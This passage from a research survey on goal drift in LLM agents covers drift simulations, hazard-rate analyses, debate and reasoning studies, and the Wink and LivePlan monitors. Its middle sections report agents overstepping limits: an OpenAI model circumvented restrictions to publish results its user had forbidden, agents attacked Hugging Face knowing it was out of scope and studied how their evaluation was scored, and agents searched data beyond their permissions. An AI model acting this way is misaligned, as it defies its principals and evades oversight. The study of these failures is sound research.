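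Stronger models can be worse than weaker ones at correcting their own errors without outside feedback. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of work on long tasks, reports a comparison in which GPT-3.5 answered 66 percent of the questions correctly and then corrected 26.8 percent of its errors. The strongest model answered 94 percent correctly but corrected only 16.7 percent of its errors. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) proposes that stronger models make "deeper" errors that resist correction, while weaker models make more errors that are easy to fix.

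If neither model changes any correct answers to wrong ones, the stronger model still ends up with errors on 5 percent of the questions, compared with about 25 percent for GPT-3.5. A low correction rate may therefore mean only that the model never made the easy errors. But high accuracy is little evidence that a model will notice a mistake it has already made.

Feedback probably explains much of the difference between these results. A wrong click usually leads to a page that looks wrong, so the agent can notice the mistake. Working on the wrong problem often produces no such signal. The cache agent saw its benchmark improve and its tests pass, which suggested that the work was going well. Duan and colleagues also count misread requirements as errors, but their overall recovery rate combines these with wrong clicks, so it does not show how often agents return to the original task after leaving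 it.

Repeated correction can also widen a task. In *LongCLI-Bench* (2026), programming agents tried each task up to three times, with feedback between attempts, and solved more problems with each round. However, the share of checks on existing functions that an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 passed fell from 95 percent after the second attempt to 90 percent after the third, and the share for one running GPT-5.1-Codex-Max fell from 85 to 80 percent. The study suggests that the last round can lead agents to change more of the program than before. An agent running GPT-5.3-Codex had no such loss and reached 100 percent.

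### Newer models in the trading simulation

The best evidence that drift itself is shrinking comes from *Inherited Goal Drift*, which repeats the stock-trading experiment of Arike and colleagues on newer models. It tests GPT-5.1, GPT-5-mini, Qwen3-235B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the last two both with and without thinking. Each model pursued profit for 30 steps under pressure to lower emissions, the direction in which the older models had drifted furthest. Apart from small fluctuations, the newer models did not drift.

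Part of the improvement may come from the system prompt, which the researchers had strengthened. A firm prompt had already reduced drift in the original experiment. But the stronger prompt cannot explain the whole improvement, because the older GPT-4o mini still drifted under it.

The newer models did less well when they took over a run that had already gone wrong. The researchers let GPT-4o mini drift for 30 steps, then had each newer model continue that run for ten more. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash without thinking generally moved further from the goal. With thinking on, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually named the right goal but struggled to act on it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini reliably returned to buying for profit. The test used only one GPT-4o mini run, so the ranking might differ with another.

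In a harder version, the agent's goal was low emissions for the first 32 steps and then switched to profit. GPT-4o mini ran those 32 steps and the next ten before a newer model took over. Only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to zero drift within ten steps. Most of the other newer models identified profit as the new goal and invested new money accordingly, but kept the low-emission stocks they already held. The researchers count this as drift because the system prompt explicitly instructed the models to use the entire budget, including those holdings.

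Some of this may be confusion about the instructions. In the version with 30 steps of pressure, GPT-5-mini no longer followed the profit goal perfectly when the researchers left out the explicit statement about existing holdings. A model that buys the right stocks but overlooks the ones it already holds may have misunderstood how much of its portfolio it had to change, which is a smaller failure than adopting the wrong goal.

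Models can also keep following the pattern of their own earlier actions after their instructions change. In another test, each model pursued profit for 15 steps, and then the researchers rewrote its system prompt to require low emissions. The GPT and Gemini models switched immediately. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without thinking consistently kept buying for profit, although Claude with thinking usually switched. Their earlier purchases had been correct under the old prompt, so they were not repeating errors.

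A model that prioritizes system instructions over user messages can still drift. When a user message openly contradicted the system prompt, both GPT models always followed the system prompt. Qwen3-235B followed it next most often, yet it was one of the models most prone to inherited drift. Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly obeyed the user in this test, but followed the rewritten system prompt in the test that used its own history.

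How well models recover also depends on the setting. The researchers built a second simulation in which an agent orders the queue in an emergency room. Its instructions put insured patients first, but deaths and messages from the administration pressure it to treat the most severe cases first. Every newer model except Qwen3-235B largely recovered after taking over from a drifting GPT-4o mini under this pressure, even though training might be expected to favour the severely ill and make recovery harder. The researchers think sorting a queue is easier than managing a portfolio because it involves fewer tools and possible actions. But even without a takeover, Gemini 2.5 Flash without thinking and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with thinking drifted somewhat in the emergency room, so a model that does well in one simulation may still drift in another.

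### Persistence and overreach in 2026

Models have also become able to complete much longer tasks. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of task that models complete half the time. *Inherited Goal Drift* cites research published in 2025 which found that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019. A model that often left its task for good could not have improved this much, so the trend suggests that models now abandon tasks of a given length less often. It does not show whether they stray less or return more often. A successful run may also include actions that the user had ruled out.

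Such actions are the main concern in OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026). The company had given staff limited access to a model that could work on its own for very long periods. In one test, the user told the model to post its results only to an internal channel. The benchmark's instructions said to publish results on a public site, and the model followed those instead. It spent about an hour finding a way past the restrictions meant to prevent this. Earlier models had given up on that part of the task.

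Trying again after a failure also lets an agent recover from a wrong click. In this case, it helped the model carry out an instruction that its user had overruled. Effective self-correction brings a model closer to its current goal, so it protects the original task only if that task is still the goal.

OpenAI also reports that its models were "worse at remembering instructions on long rollouts" (long runs), and that training to improve this produced a model that stayed aligned for longer. This supports the view that a request loses influence as a run gets longer, though the company gives no figures. OpenAI paused access to the model, added a monitor that reviews the whole run instead of single actions, and restored limited access. It says it has seen no serious circumvention of its safeguards since then.

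In another incident that July, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation attacked the company Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that agents had turned from their assigned tasks to learning how the evaluation scored them, and that they joined the attack despite recognising that it was out of scope. Many had unintentionally been given impossible tasks.

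These accounts describe deliberate overreach more than gradual drift, since the agents in the July attack knew, by their own reasoning, that they were going beyond their task. But such incidents are a poor sample of drift, because people investigate break-ins and are not alerted when an agent slowly turns a repair into an optimisation. According to The Decoder, METR has documented dozens of further incidents across all major AI companies and wants companies to log them systematically. Counting incidents cannot show whether drift is becoming rarer unless someone also counts the runs that went well.

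Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, built 648 controlled tests in which an agent can finish the job within its permissions but sees a tempting shortcut outside them. For example, an agent drafting a follow-up email has the contact record it needs but might also search a manager's mailbox, without being told to, to improve the draft. The table shows the share of runs in which each of six models, out of 13 tested, completed the task, overstepped its permissions, and completed the task without overstepping.

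| Model | Completed | Overstepped | Completed without overstepping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B | 92.5% | 60.5% | 37.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.3% | 57.1% | 39.9% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 91.9% | 43.4% | 52.7% |
| Ministral-3-14B | 82.5% | 23.6% | 62.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 62.7% | 16.8% | 53.3% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 26.9% | 2.9% | 25.1% |

The models that completed the most tasks also overstepped most often. The shortcuts were seldom necessary, since at least one run succeeded without any in 86 percent of the tasks analysed. The models that overstepped least did so partly because they did less overall. Size alone does not explain the pattern, since the largest Qwen model overstepped less often than one a tenth of its size.

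Most of the overstepping happened early in the run, when agents collected too much data. In a smaller group of later cases, agents expanded the task or kept going too long. If agents exceeded their limits gradually, most cases should have come later.

The rates are much higher than they would be in ordinary use. Cao and colleagues call their benchmark a stress test and kept a task only if at least two of eight trial runs took a shortcut. Qwen3.6-35B produced half of those trial runs, which may have inflated its rate. The limits include unwritten professional norms, so an agent may have crossed some limits without knowing they applied.

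Many of these runs would pass if judged only by their final output, because a well-written email serves the user's request whether or not the agent searched a mailbox to write it. The agents kept to the task but exceeded the limits on how they could do it. The kind of self-correction that Duan and colleagues observed would not catch this, because the extra search worked for the agent's purposes.

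## Whether the departure is gradual or sudden

A run should leave its task gradually if small deviations accumulate, or suddenly if one step decides the outcome. Both claims are about single runs, but most published results are averages over many runs. People who call drift progressive may mean that each run leaves its task gradually, or that each run leaves suddenly and more runs have left as the number of steps grows.

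Suppose researchers score ten runs after every step, from 1 for work fully on the task to 0 for work on something else. If the runs slide, each might lose 0.1 per step. If they jump, one might drop from 1 to 0 at step 1, another at step 2, and so on up to step 10. The average score after step k is the same in both cases:

mean = 1 − k/10

After step 5, both averages are 0.5. Every sliding run scores 0.5, so the variance across runs is 0. Five of the jumping runs score 1 and five score 0, so each is 0.5 away from the average and the variance is 0.25.

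With real data, variance alone would not distinguish gradual from sudden departures, because runs that slide at different speeds also differ from one another. A better measure is the largest loss in a single step as a share of the run's total loss. That share is 0.1 for the sliding runs and 1 for the jumping ones. Calculating it requires a score after every step, on a scale that allows values between success and failure. Failure attribution labels can't provide this, since each failed run is labeled with exactly one step.

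In the coding experiment by Saebo and colleagues, the share of GPT-5 mini's ten runs that broke one rule rose from zero at the first step to 100 percent by the ninth. But each run either kept or broke the rule at any given step, so the rise may consist of ten sudden changes. Averages can also hide what happens within a run. *I May Not Have Articulated Myself Clearly* (2026) notes that two chains of reasoning can have similar average entropy, a measure of the model's uncertainty about the next token, but become unstable in very different ways.

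### Hazard rates

For runs that jump, the hazard rate describes when they do so. It is the chance that a run fails at the next step, given that it has not failed yet. If T is the step at which a run fails, the hazard at step t and the share of runs that survive n steps are

hₜ = P(T = t | T ≥ t)

S(n) = (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)…(1 − hₙ)

A constant hazard h gives exponential survival, S(n) = (1 − h)ⁿ, as in LeCun's calculation.

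If small deviations accumulate until the model leaves its task, a run that is still on task should become more likely to leave it as the run gets longer, because a smaller further deviation would be enough. If an early step usually decides the outcome, the risk should be high at first and low for runs that get past the early choices.

However, a rising hazard does not show that any run leaves its task gradually. In the example above, one of the ten jumping runs fails at each step from 1 to 10. The hazard rises from 10 percent at step 1, when one of ten runs fails, to 100 percent at step 10, when the only remaining run fails, although every run stays on its task until it fails.

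### Half-lives and later refits

The most discussed hazard estimates come from METR's tests of how long a task AI agents can complete. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, analysed the results on 170 tasks, mostly in software and research engineering. He assumed a constant chance of failure for each minute a human would need to do the task. This assumption fitted the results about as well as METR's own curve, which has one more parameter.

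On this model, each agent has a half-life, which is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. The length at which an agent succeeds 80 percent of the time should be ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or about 0.32, of its half-life. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR measured 15 minutes at 80 percent success and 59 minutes at 50 percent, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. He suggested that long tasks consist of many subtasks that must all succeed, and that agents are not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

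Hamilton (2026) refitted the data with a Weibull curve, which allows the hazard to change:

S(t) = exp(−(t/s)ᵏ)

Here s sets the time scale. The hazard is constant if k is 1, rises if k is above 1 and falls if k is below 1. Hamilton found k below 1 for every model, mostly 0.6 to 0.9 for the leading ones, and about 0.37 for humans. He took this to mean that models do not accumulate errors and that their risk falls as they go on. In February 2026, Ord accepted the result in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* and abandoned the constant hazard rate.

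A falling hazard within each task would count against accumulation, but a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same curve. Suppose that at every length, half of the tasks carry a constant 1 percent risk of failure per minute and the other half carry 10 percent. The average risk in the first minute is 5.5 percent. An agent completes 82 percent of the easy 20-minute tasks but only 12 percent of the hard ones, so most of its successes are on easy tasks. Comparing 20-minute tasks with 21-minute tasks would then give an estimated risk of only 2.2 percent for the extra minute. Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote to his original analysis, and Hamilton also warned that length and difficulty are hard to separate in METR's data.

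Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that if tasks may differ in difficulty, any falling curve across tasks is compatible with a falling, constant or rising hazard within each task. Repeated runs of the same task can help distinguish these possibilities, but more measurements of the curve would not.

If the risk per minute is constant, two runs of a 10-minute task expose the agent to as much risk as one run of an equally demanding 20-minute task. The chance that both short runs succeed should therefore equal the chance that the long run does. If risk rises during a task, two fresh starts are safer than one long run. With a Weibull hazard, the chance that two runs of length t both succeed is

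P₂(t) = S(2^(1/k) · t)

For a 10-minute task, this equals the chance of completing one 20-minute task if k is 1, one 14-minute task if k is 2, and one 40-minute task if k is 0.5.

Applying this to two releases of METR's data, Zhao found no clear sign of a falling hazard in any model in the main analyses. The estimates pointed to a rising hazard for each of the five strongest models in the older release. These estimates compare runs from different batches, because runs launched together may share a fault that makes their results agree, which would look like a rising hazard. The newer release gives less consistent results. Nine of its ten strongest models showed a rising hazard in the basic analysis, but none did when Zhao kept only the tasks that people had actually been timed on.

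The evidence for a rising hazard also depends on the assumption that a short task resembles the beginning of a long one, which METR's data cannot test. If tasks get harder for an agent faster than the time humans need for them increases, the calculation still indicates a rising hazard even though the risk within a task does not rise.

Task failure also includes much more than drift, so ordinary mistakes could raise the hazard of failure while the hazard of drift stays flat.

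Researchers can avoid the comparison between tasks by following runs step by step. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) does this for episodes of up to 20 steps, which end when an agent makes a claim instead of waiting longer. Its statistical model estimates a separate baseline for every step, so the hazard can rise, fall or do both. Ending a wait differs from changing task, but the method would work for drift if someone recorded the step when each run first stopped serving the request.

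*ContextEcho* (2026) provides some evidence on the timing of persona drift, which differs from state drift in that it concerns how a model presents itself. It probed four Anthropic models at eight points in a long coding session and counted a gap of more than 0.30 as drift. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a gap of 0.68 by the first step. Sonnet 4.6 went from 0.04 after five steps to 0.68 by step 25, and Haiku 4.5 went from 0.24 at the first step to 0.64 by the fifth. Opus 4.1 never crossed the threshold in 1,500 steps. A single average would hide these differences, and even the separate results don't show whether Sonnet 4.6 changed at one step or over twenty.

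### Small losses and complete reversals in debates

The study of problem drift by Becker and colleagues allows a more direct comparison because its FOCUS score measures how the quality of each debate's solution changes from round to round. In each debate, three copies of a model take on different expert roles and discuss a problem for seven rounds. In each round, every debater writes one message that either agrees with the current solution or proposes another, and then the group votes. The debaters see only the previous round and the solution that won its vote. In 99 percent of cases, they first agreed within two rounds, so most of the debate took place after that.

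The table covers seven of the ten datasets, with Llama-3.1-70B as the debaters. A debate counts as drifting if its solution got worse at any point. The last column is the average number of losing rounds per debate divided by the share of debates that drifted.

| Task | Drifted | Of these, recovered | Losing rounds per drifting debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrasing | 88.6% | 19.8% | 2.5 |
| Translation | 76.3% | 8.5% | 1.9 |
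| News summaries | 74.6% | 19.0% | 1.7 |
| Following instructions | 20.8% | 44.7% | 1.2 |
| Fill-in-the-blank reasoning | 14.9% | 39.4% | 1.1 |
| Algebra problems | 8.4% | 39.1% | 1.1 |
| Questions that need a strategy | 6.6% | 18.5% | 1.1 |

Becker and colleagues describe both gradual and sudden drift. When the debaters produce text, they make small changes that gradually lower its quality. According to the paper's abstract, 76 to 89 percent of these debates drift, although its table lists 74.6 percent for summaries. Drift is rarer on reasoning and knowledge questions, but there the group switches from a correct answer to a completely wrong one.

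The scoring explains at least part of this contrast. For the three text tasks, the score measures similarity to a reference text on a continuous scale from 0 to 1. Almost any rewording changes it, so most debates will lose some score at some point. Answers to the other tasks in the table are scored as either right or wrong. A debate on one of these tasks can only lose the full score in one step, and it must recover before it can lose again, so the scoring almost guarantees a result of about one losing round per drifting debate.

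One of the translation debates shows that a loss may mean little. The debaters translated a German sentence as "To make such a statement would be arrogant and condescending", then spent a round arguing that "assertion" was more precise than "statement" and "presumptuous" better than "arrogant". Becker and colleagues give this as an example of drift, but the debaters were still translating the same sentence.

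A debate about a meal plan is a closer example of a changed problem. Fernando may have three lunches and three dinners a week at a cafeteria that closes on weekends, and he goes home for dinner on Fridays. He can choose his lunches from five days and his dinners from four, which gives 10 × 4 = 40 combinations. All three debaters accepted this in the first round. In the next, one got stuck repeating a phrase, and another claimed that Friday had to be one of the lunch days. The group voted for 6 × 4 = 24 combinations. That answer would be right if the problem had required a Friday lunch, so a premise changed within a single round.

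On MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions from many fields, the losses came mostly at the start. Average accuracy fell by about 2.3 points between the first two rounds, about 1 point in the next round, and between 0.3 and 0.6 points in each round after that. Accumulation would make the losses grow from round to round. But the early losses could also occur because the groups most likely to abandon the right answer do so first, just as hard tasks fail first in METR's data and leave the easier ones. The setup also limits accumulation, because debaters see nothing older than the previous round except the solution they voted for.

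The human analysis of 170 drifting debates also cannot show whether the drift was gradual or sudden, because the eight experts read only six messages from each debate, covering the round in which the score fell and the one before it. They could see what went wrong at the drop but not whether the debate had been moving toward it for several rounds. For 29 of the excerpts, they chose "None of these" instead of any of the suggested faults. No two experts read the same excerpt, so the analysis cannot measure how much they would have agreed.

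Becker and colleagues also measured the similarity between the debaters' messages and the task description. This similarity also fell most at the start, but it had almost no correlation with FOCUS (0.024), so debates that moved away from the wording of the task were hardly more likely to lose quality.

To reduce drift, the researchers added a fourth agent, DRIFTPolicy, which comments when a debate's solution gets worse and advises the other agents how to improve it. They report that this mitigates 31 percent of cases, but the reduction is smaller in their MMLU-Pro counts. Of 373 debates, an average of 49.0 drifted without help and 39.7 with the advice, a 19 percent reduction. Discarding the bad round and generating it again lowered the average to 35.7, a 27 percent reduction. Both methods used the correct answers to detect when a solution had got worse.

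Redoing the last round worked at least as well as advice, which is mild evidence that the reversals were sudden. If a debate had drifted over several rounds, redoing only the last one should have helped little.

In practice, nobody has the correct answers during a debate, so the researchers' automatic detector, DRIFTJudge, compares the solutions from two consecutive rounds. It caught 57 percent of the losses, but only 15 percent of its alarms were correct. Even so, using it with advice reduced the fall in accuracy over seven rounds from 4.65 points to 3.13, and using it with a second try reduced the fall to 2.59. In debates where Llama agents edited a shared draft instead of voting, both methods made the fall larger.

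In a supplementary test with the newer gpt-5-mini, 58.9 percent of 355 debates on MMLU-Pro ended worse than they began, compared with 8.7 percent for Llama. However, none of the gpt-5-mini debates kept a correct answer through all seven rounds, which is implausible for a strong model and may mean that the answers were extracted or scored incorrectly.

### Cutting a chain of reasoning into tenths

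A chain of thought normally has only one answer, at the end. To get earlier answers, Ballon, Verbeken and colleagues (*Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, 2026) had five open models reason about multiple-choice questions, cut each chain after every tenth of its length, and forced the model to answer at once from the part it had. At each cut, they recorded the probability of every option.

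On average, more reasoning helped. On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, accuracy rose from 31–42 percent with no reasoning to 49–73 percent with the full chain, depending on the model. The probability of the model's final answer also rose along the way.

Reasoning can lead a model away from a correct answer even while it raises accuracy overall. On GPQA Diamond, between 7 and 11 percent of the answers were right before any reasoning and wrong at the end. On MMLU-Pro, the share was 4 to 5 percent.

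Some of the lost answers were probably lucky guesses. GPQA Diamond questions have four options, so random guessing is right a quarter of the time, and a model will often lose an answer it guessed once it starts to reason. MMLU-Pro questions have up to ten options, so fewer guesses are right, which may partly explain the lower rate of loss. The comparison also uses only the start and end of the chain, so it does not show where the answer was lost.

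The cuts in between show how often the leading answer changes. On MMLU-Pro, changes generally became rarer as the reasoning went on, while on GPQA Diamond their frequency stayed fairly stable except in the first and last tenths of the reasoning. The leading answer always changes all at once, even if the probabilities behind it have been moving for some time.

Ballon and colleagues did find one clear case of a late loss. Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell substantially over the last tenth of the chain. In 27 percent of its chains, the model boxed its final answer in mathematical notation, which biased the forced answer toward option A. The drop was sudden, but it came from this formatting habit, not from a change of problem.

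A model may also reach a fragile state, in which it favours the right answer but further reasoning tends to lead it away from that answer. One could test for this by keeping the chain up to that point and letting the model continue from there many times. If most continuations ended in a wrong answer, the state would be fragile. But a lucky guess on a hard question would give the same result, so the test would also have to check whether the reasoning up to that point supported the answer.

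Ballon and colleagues also gave other, mostly stronger models unfinished chains that had led to a wrong answer. When allowed to continue reasoning on GPQA Diamond, these models reached the right answer in 43 to 68 percent of cases when given the first fifth of the chain, but in only 26 to 50 percent when given the first four fifths. This suggests that a wrong line of reasoning becomes harder to leave as it grows. But the questions on which a chain is still wrong after four fifths are likely to be harder, which would lower the rate even if chain length had no effect.

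### Transitions between kinds of reasoning

In *Characterizing and Mitigating Reasoning Drift in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) analysed thousands of chains and concluded that models "get locked into flawed reasoning patterns". They call this "reasoning drift", so the term also covers wrong solutions to the right problem.

According to a third-party summary on the website Paper Notes, the researchers studied chains of mathematical steps in which every step had 100 alternative continuations. They sorted the steps into eight categories by function, such as setting up the problem, making a plan, computing and checking. For each step, they measured how often an alternative continuation turned a success into a failure or the reverse. This happened in more than 47 percent of cases early in the chain and became much less common later.

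The summary calls this a funnel, in which the first steps decide a great deal and later ones follow a fixed path. This resembles the view that one early step decides the outcome, but the early figure of 47 percent is close to chance. If a model solves a problem half the time, two independent attempts will have different outcomes in 50 percent of cases. The early figure may therefore mean that the outcome was still open at that point. The figure also declines partly because a continuation from a late step replaces much less of the chain.

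The transitions between functions are more informative about drift. According to the same summary, the models in failed chains often went straight from the question to a plan without setting up the problem, and they often avoided steps for expressing or dealing with uncertainty. A model that plans before it has recorded the given facts could easily solve a slightly different problem, though the analysis records only whether the final answer was right. In these failed chains, the Llama model tended to stay in the same function, while the Qwen model jumped between functions and often returned to earlier ones.

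To correct these patterns, Zhang and colleagues add a vector to the model's activations, the numbers inside the network, whenever they resemble those that precede a bad transition. According to the summary, this raised the AIME 2024 score of a distilled Llama model with 8 billion parameters from 35.0 to 55.6 percent, and that of a 14-billion Qwen model from 54.4 to 62.5 percent. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the larger gain is about six problems. Vectors chosen for the wrong starting function or the wrong target function still helped slightly, while fully random ones did severe damage. Matching the vector to the transition therefore seems to matter, but part of the benefit comes from a general push toward better reasoning. The correction acts on every token, so it could succeed whether the model makes one bad transition or many small ones.

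### Which tasks show which shape

Gradual decline is most plausible when a model repeatedly revises a text, such as a translation or a summary, because each revision can make it slightly worse. The debates with several losing rounds fit this description. In those debates, the decline is mostly in quality, and the debaters usually keep working on the same text.

Even when a score can register small losses, the decline is not always gradual. The document-editing experiments by Laban, Schnabel and Neville also used a continuous score, but drops of at least 10 points in one round trip accounted for most of the damage. One edit can remove a whole section of a ledger, while a single sentence contains too little for one paraphrase to lose much.

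The departure is usually sudden when one choice settles the rest, as in multiple-choice questions and mathematics. For example, a group that adopts a false condition about Friday lunches changes the problem in one message. Reversals in the debates were most common at the start, and early parts of a mathematical chain leave more undecided than later ones. Both findings are hard to reconcile with a risk that builds up steadily, although it could still do so on particular questions.

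In conversations with repeated pressure, the departure is partly sudden and partly gradual. In Kruthof's experiment, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's departures from constraints rose mostly at the first request for changes, then a little more in later turns. The experiment did not show whether each proposal moved a little further from the brief or more proposals crossed a limit.

For long agent tasks, the best available estimates suggest a constant or rising hazard of failure, though they are subject to the doubts about METR's data described above. None of these studies scored every step of many individual runs for whether the agent was still doing what the user had asked. The result would depend on what was scored. In the cache example, the agent gave a growing share of its attention to speed from step 3 to step 6, so scoring its notes would show a gradual departure. Scoring its changes to the program's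 working code would show a sudden one at step 6, when it replaced the list with a hash table.

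## What brings a drifting model back, and what that says about the cause

Each explanation of drift implies a different remedy, so researchers can test the explanations by comparing how well the remedies work. The remedy that fits the true cause should work better than the others. If capable models correct themselves, many runs will return to the original task without any remedy, so a fair comparison must include untreated runs.

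Each of the other four views has a remedy that has already worked somewhere:

| View | Remedy | Earlier result |
|---|---|---|
| Errors accumulate | Remove the model's own errors | A sliding window kept a running total correct for longer |
| One step decides | Undo the responsible step | Removing one reply improved 64 percent of conversations that had gone badly |
| The request loses its hold | Restate the request | Reminders lowered divergence by 6 to 12 percent in simulated customer service |
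| Another task pulls the model | Rule out the other task | A firm system prompt greatly reduced drift in the trading simulation |

These results come from different tasks and models, so they cannot show which remedy is strongest, let alone which cause is most common. Agents often fail to recover from their mistakes, though. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026), which sorts 6,967 mistakes by agents on long tasks, agents recovered from their first mistake in only 30.5 percent of runs and never detected it in 38.5 percent.

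### Wink, an observer for coding agents

Nanda, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Wink*, describe a system that monitors the coding agents used by thousands of developers at Meta. They read hundreds of runs that developers had marked "Dislike" and sorted the faults into three classes. They then used a language model to look for the same faults in about 43,000 ordinary runs from five weeks of use.

- Specification drift is any departure from what the user asked for. In 15.95 percent of runs, the agent did not follow instructions, for example by ignoring a constraint or giving an answer only loosely related to the request. In 6.62 percent, it made changes nobody had requested.
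- Reasoning problems are mainly infinite loops, such as three or more similar tool calls in a row (5.21 percent).
- Tool call failures are repeated errors in using a tool, such as wrong arguments that the agent does not correct (14.02 percent).

Classifiers flagged at least one fault in 29.2 percent of runs, and several faults in some. The researchers required at least 80 percent of a classifier's alarms to be correct, so some of these runs were flagged wrongly. A classifier tuned this way also tends to miss real cases.

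Only the first class, failure to follow instructions, concerns drift, and it also includes omitted details, which can be ordinary mistakes. An agent stuck in a loop, such as reading the same file ten times, may still be trying to do what the user wants. Claude Opus 4.5 failed to follow instructions in fewer runs than Sonnet 4.5 (13.2 against 18.7 percent) but looped in more of them (3.6 against 2.2 percent).

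Wink corrects a run in three steps:

1. At a fixed interval, which was five steps in one experiment, the software sends the run so far to an observer model. The agent keeps working in the meantime.
2. The observer checks the run for the listed faults. If it finds one, it names the fault, gives its reasons and writes short instructions on what to do and what to avoid.
3. After each action by the agent, the software checks whether the observer has answered. If so, it inserts the instructions into the conversation as a system reminder, which the user does not see.

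In one run, the user asked for a thorough review with a particular tool, but the agent started collecting the changes and reading the code by hand. The observer told the agent to call the tool with the requested setting, and it did.

Nanda and colleagues measured recovery in 10,554 runs with at least one intervention:

| Fault | Recovered, one intervention | Recovered, several interventions |
|---|---|---|
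| Specification drift | 87.8% | 78.5% |
| Reasoning problems | 94.3% | 73.8% |
| Tool call failures | 91.6% | 87.9% |
| All | 90.9% | 79.1% |

A judge model counted a run as recovered if the agent made clear progress and the fault did not return within 15 steps, so a run that drifted again at step 16 would still count. The researchers checked tens of the judge's verdicts by hand and found that about 86 percent of the recoveries were genuine.

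The way the researchers sorted the runs also raises the figures in the first column. If one intervention fails, the observer will usually intervene again, which moves the run to the second column. The table also has no untreated runs, so it doesn't show how many would have recovered without intervention. Nanda and colleagues saw agents that had already recovered by the time the guidance arrived, and in the study by Duan and colleagues, agents repaired 52 percent of their errors without help.

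A controlled comparison found a smaller effect. In some runs the observer only recorded faults, and in others it also sent corrections. It found faults in 18.6 percent of its checks in the first group and 15.1 percent in the second, a drop of about a fifth. The difference is statistically significant, but the evidence is weaker than that suggests because the test treats about 8,000 checks from only 1,470 runs as independent. The figures also combine all types of fault, so the effect on drift is unknown. In a separate 15-day trial, developers using Wink stepped in 4.2 percent less often and used 5.3 percent fewer tokens per session, but neither measure shows whether the finished code matched the request.

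Four members of the team read a sample of runs to find out why agents recovered. Among the recoveries, 39 percent involved breaking a loop, 26 percent a reminder of the original task with an updated plan, 17 percent an instruction not to overdo the work, and 17 percent the right arguments for a tool. These are shares of the successes, so they do not show which kind of guidance works best. In 37 percent of the failures, the agent ignored the guidance, even though it was among the newest text in the context. Some of these failures may count against the view that restating the request is enough, but the 37 percent covers every kind of fault, not only drift.

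### LivePlan, a monitor that follows rules

Wink's observer both decides whether a run is in trouble and writes the correction. Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents*, argue that a model asked to both diagnose and advise tends to find problems that don't exist. In their system, LivePlan, fixed rules decide when to intervene, and a language model, the advisor, only writes the advice.

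LivePlan works with SWE-agent, whose system prompt contains a plan: find the bug, reproduce it, patch the code and validate the patch. Before each action, the monitor assigns the action to a phase of the plan and adds it to a graph of the run. It then looks for ten signals in four groups:

| Group | What sets it off | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Plan violation | Patching before finding the bug, finishing without a patch, or submitting without validation | Block the action and advise |
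| Oscillation | Repeating a line of thought or a cycle of actions | Block the action and advise |
| Long stagnation | More than seven steps in a row in one phase | Advise |
| Repeated action | Returning to an earlier action | Advise |

The advisor reads the bug report, the recent steps and its own last advice, and recommends only the next step. LivePlan consults it at most once every five steps and otherwise sends a standard message. After LivePlan blocks five actions in a row, it lets the agent continue.

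Few of these signals concern drift to another task. The most relevant is finishing without a patch, which would catch an agent that explained a repair instead of making it. Skipping validation breaks the plan in the system prompt, but a perfect patch would still satisfy the user. Oscillation and repeated actions show only that the agent is repeating itself. Stagnation is ambiguous, because an agent that spends ten steps on its test scripts may have abandoned the bug, while another may need ten steps to search a large project.

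No rule checks the code against the request. The cache agent could pass all three plan rules by studying the code, timing it, changing it and timing it again. If it ran the same benchmark repeatedly, that might happen to count as a repeated action and bring in the advisor, which would read the user's message. Liu and colleagues found at least one signal in 86 percent of plain SWE-agent runs on SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark related to SWE-bench Verified, but these signals are far too broad to treat that figure as a rate of drift.

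The table gives the share of SWE-bench Pro tasks that agents solved with the full system and with parts of it.

| Agent's model | SWE-agent alone | Rules with standard messages | Advisor every five steps, no rules | LivePlan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 21.8% | 25.0% | 28.8% | 34.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13.2% | 18.9% | 26.1% | 28.4% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 52.5% | 54.2% | 54.5% | 58.0% |

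The largest gain was 15.2 percentage points, and the average across both benchmarks was 9.9. LivePlan increased the cost of a task by $0.08 on average, with changes ranging from $0.05 less to $0.26 more.

Chance affects these gains. Liu and colleagues repeated the comparison using only the SWE-bench Pro tasks on which the plain agent got the same result twice, and the gains fell to 7.2, 9.9 and 3.4 points. About half of each original gain therefore came from the 12 to 20 percent of tasks on which the plain agent's results varied.

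The gains also depend heavily on the advisor, which was always a stronger model than the agent. Standard messages, which can alert an agent that it is stuck but can't explain how to fix the bug, added less than 6 points for every model. In one run, the advisor listed all five elements of the correct repair. Some of the benefit therefore comes from help with solving the problem, which an agent could use whether or not it had drifted.

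Other cases look more like a return to the task. In a run on the Ansible project, a plain DeepSeek-V3 agent wrote an incomplete patch, failed to set up its tests, and kept writing new test scripts until it failed after 55 steps. In a similar run with LivePlan, the advisor told the agent at step 22 to leave the tests and return to the main logic, and the agent submitted a working patch at step 33.

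### What developers do

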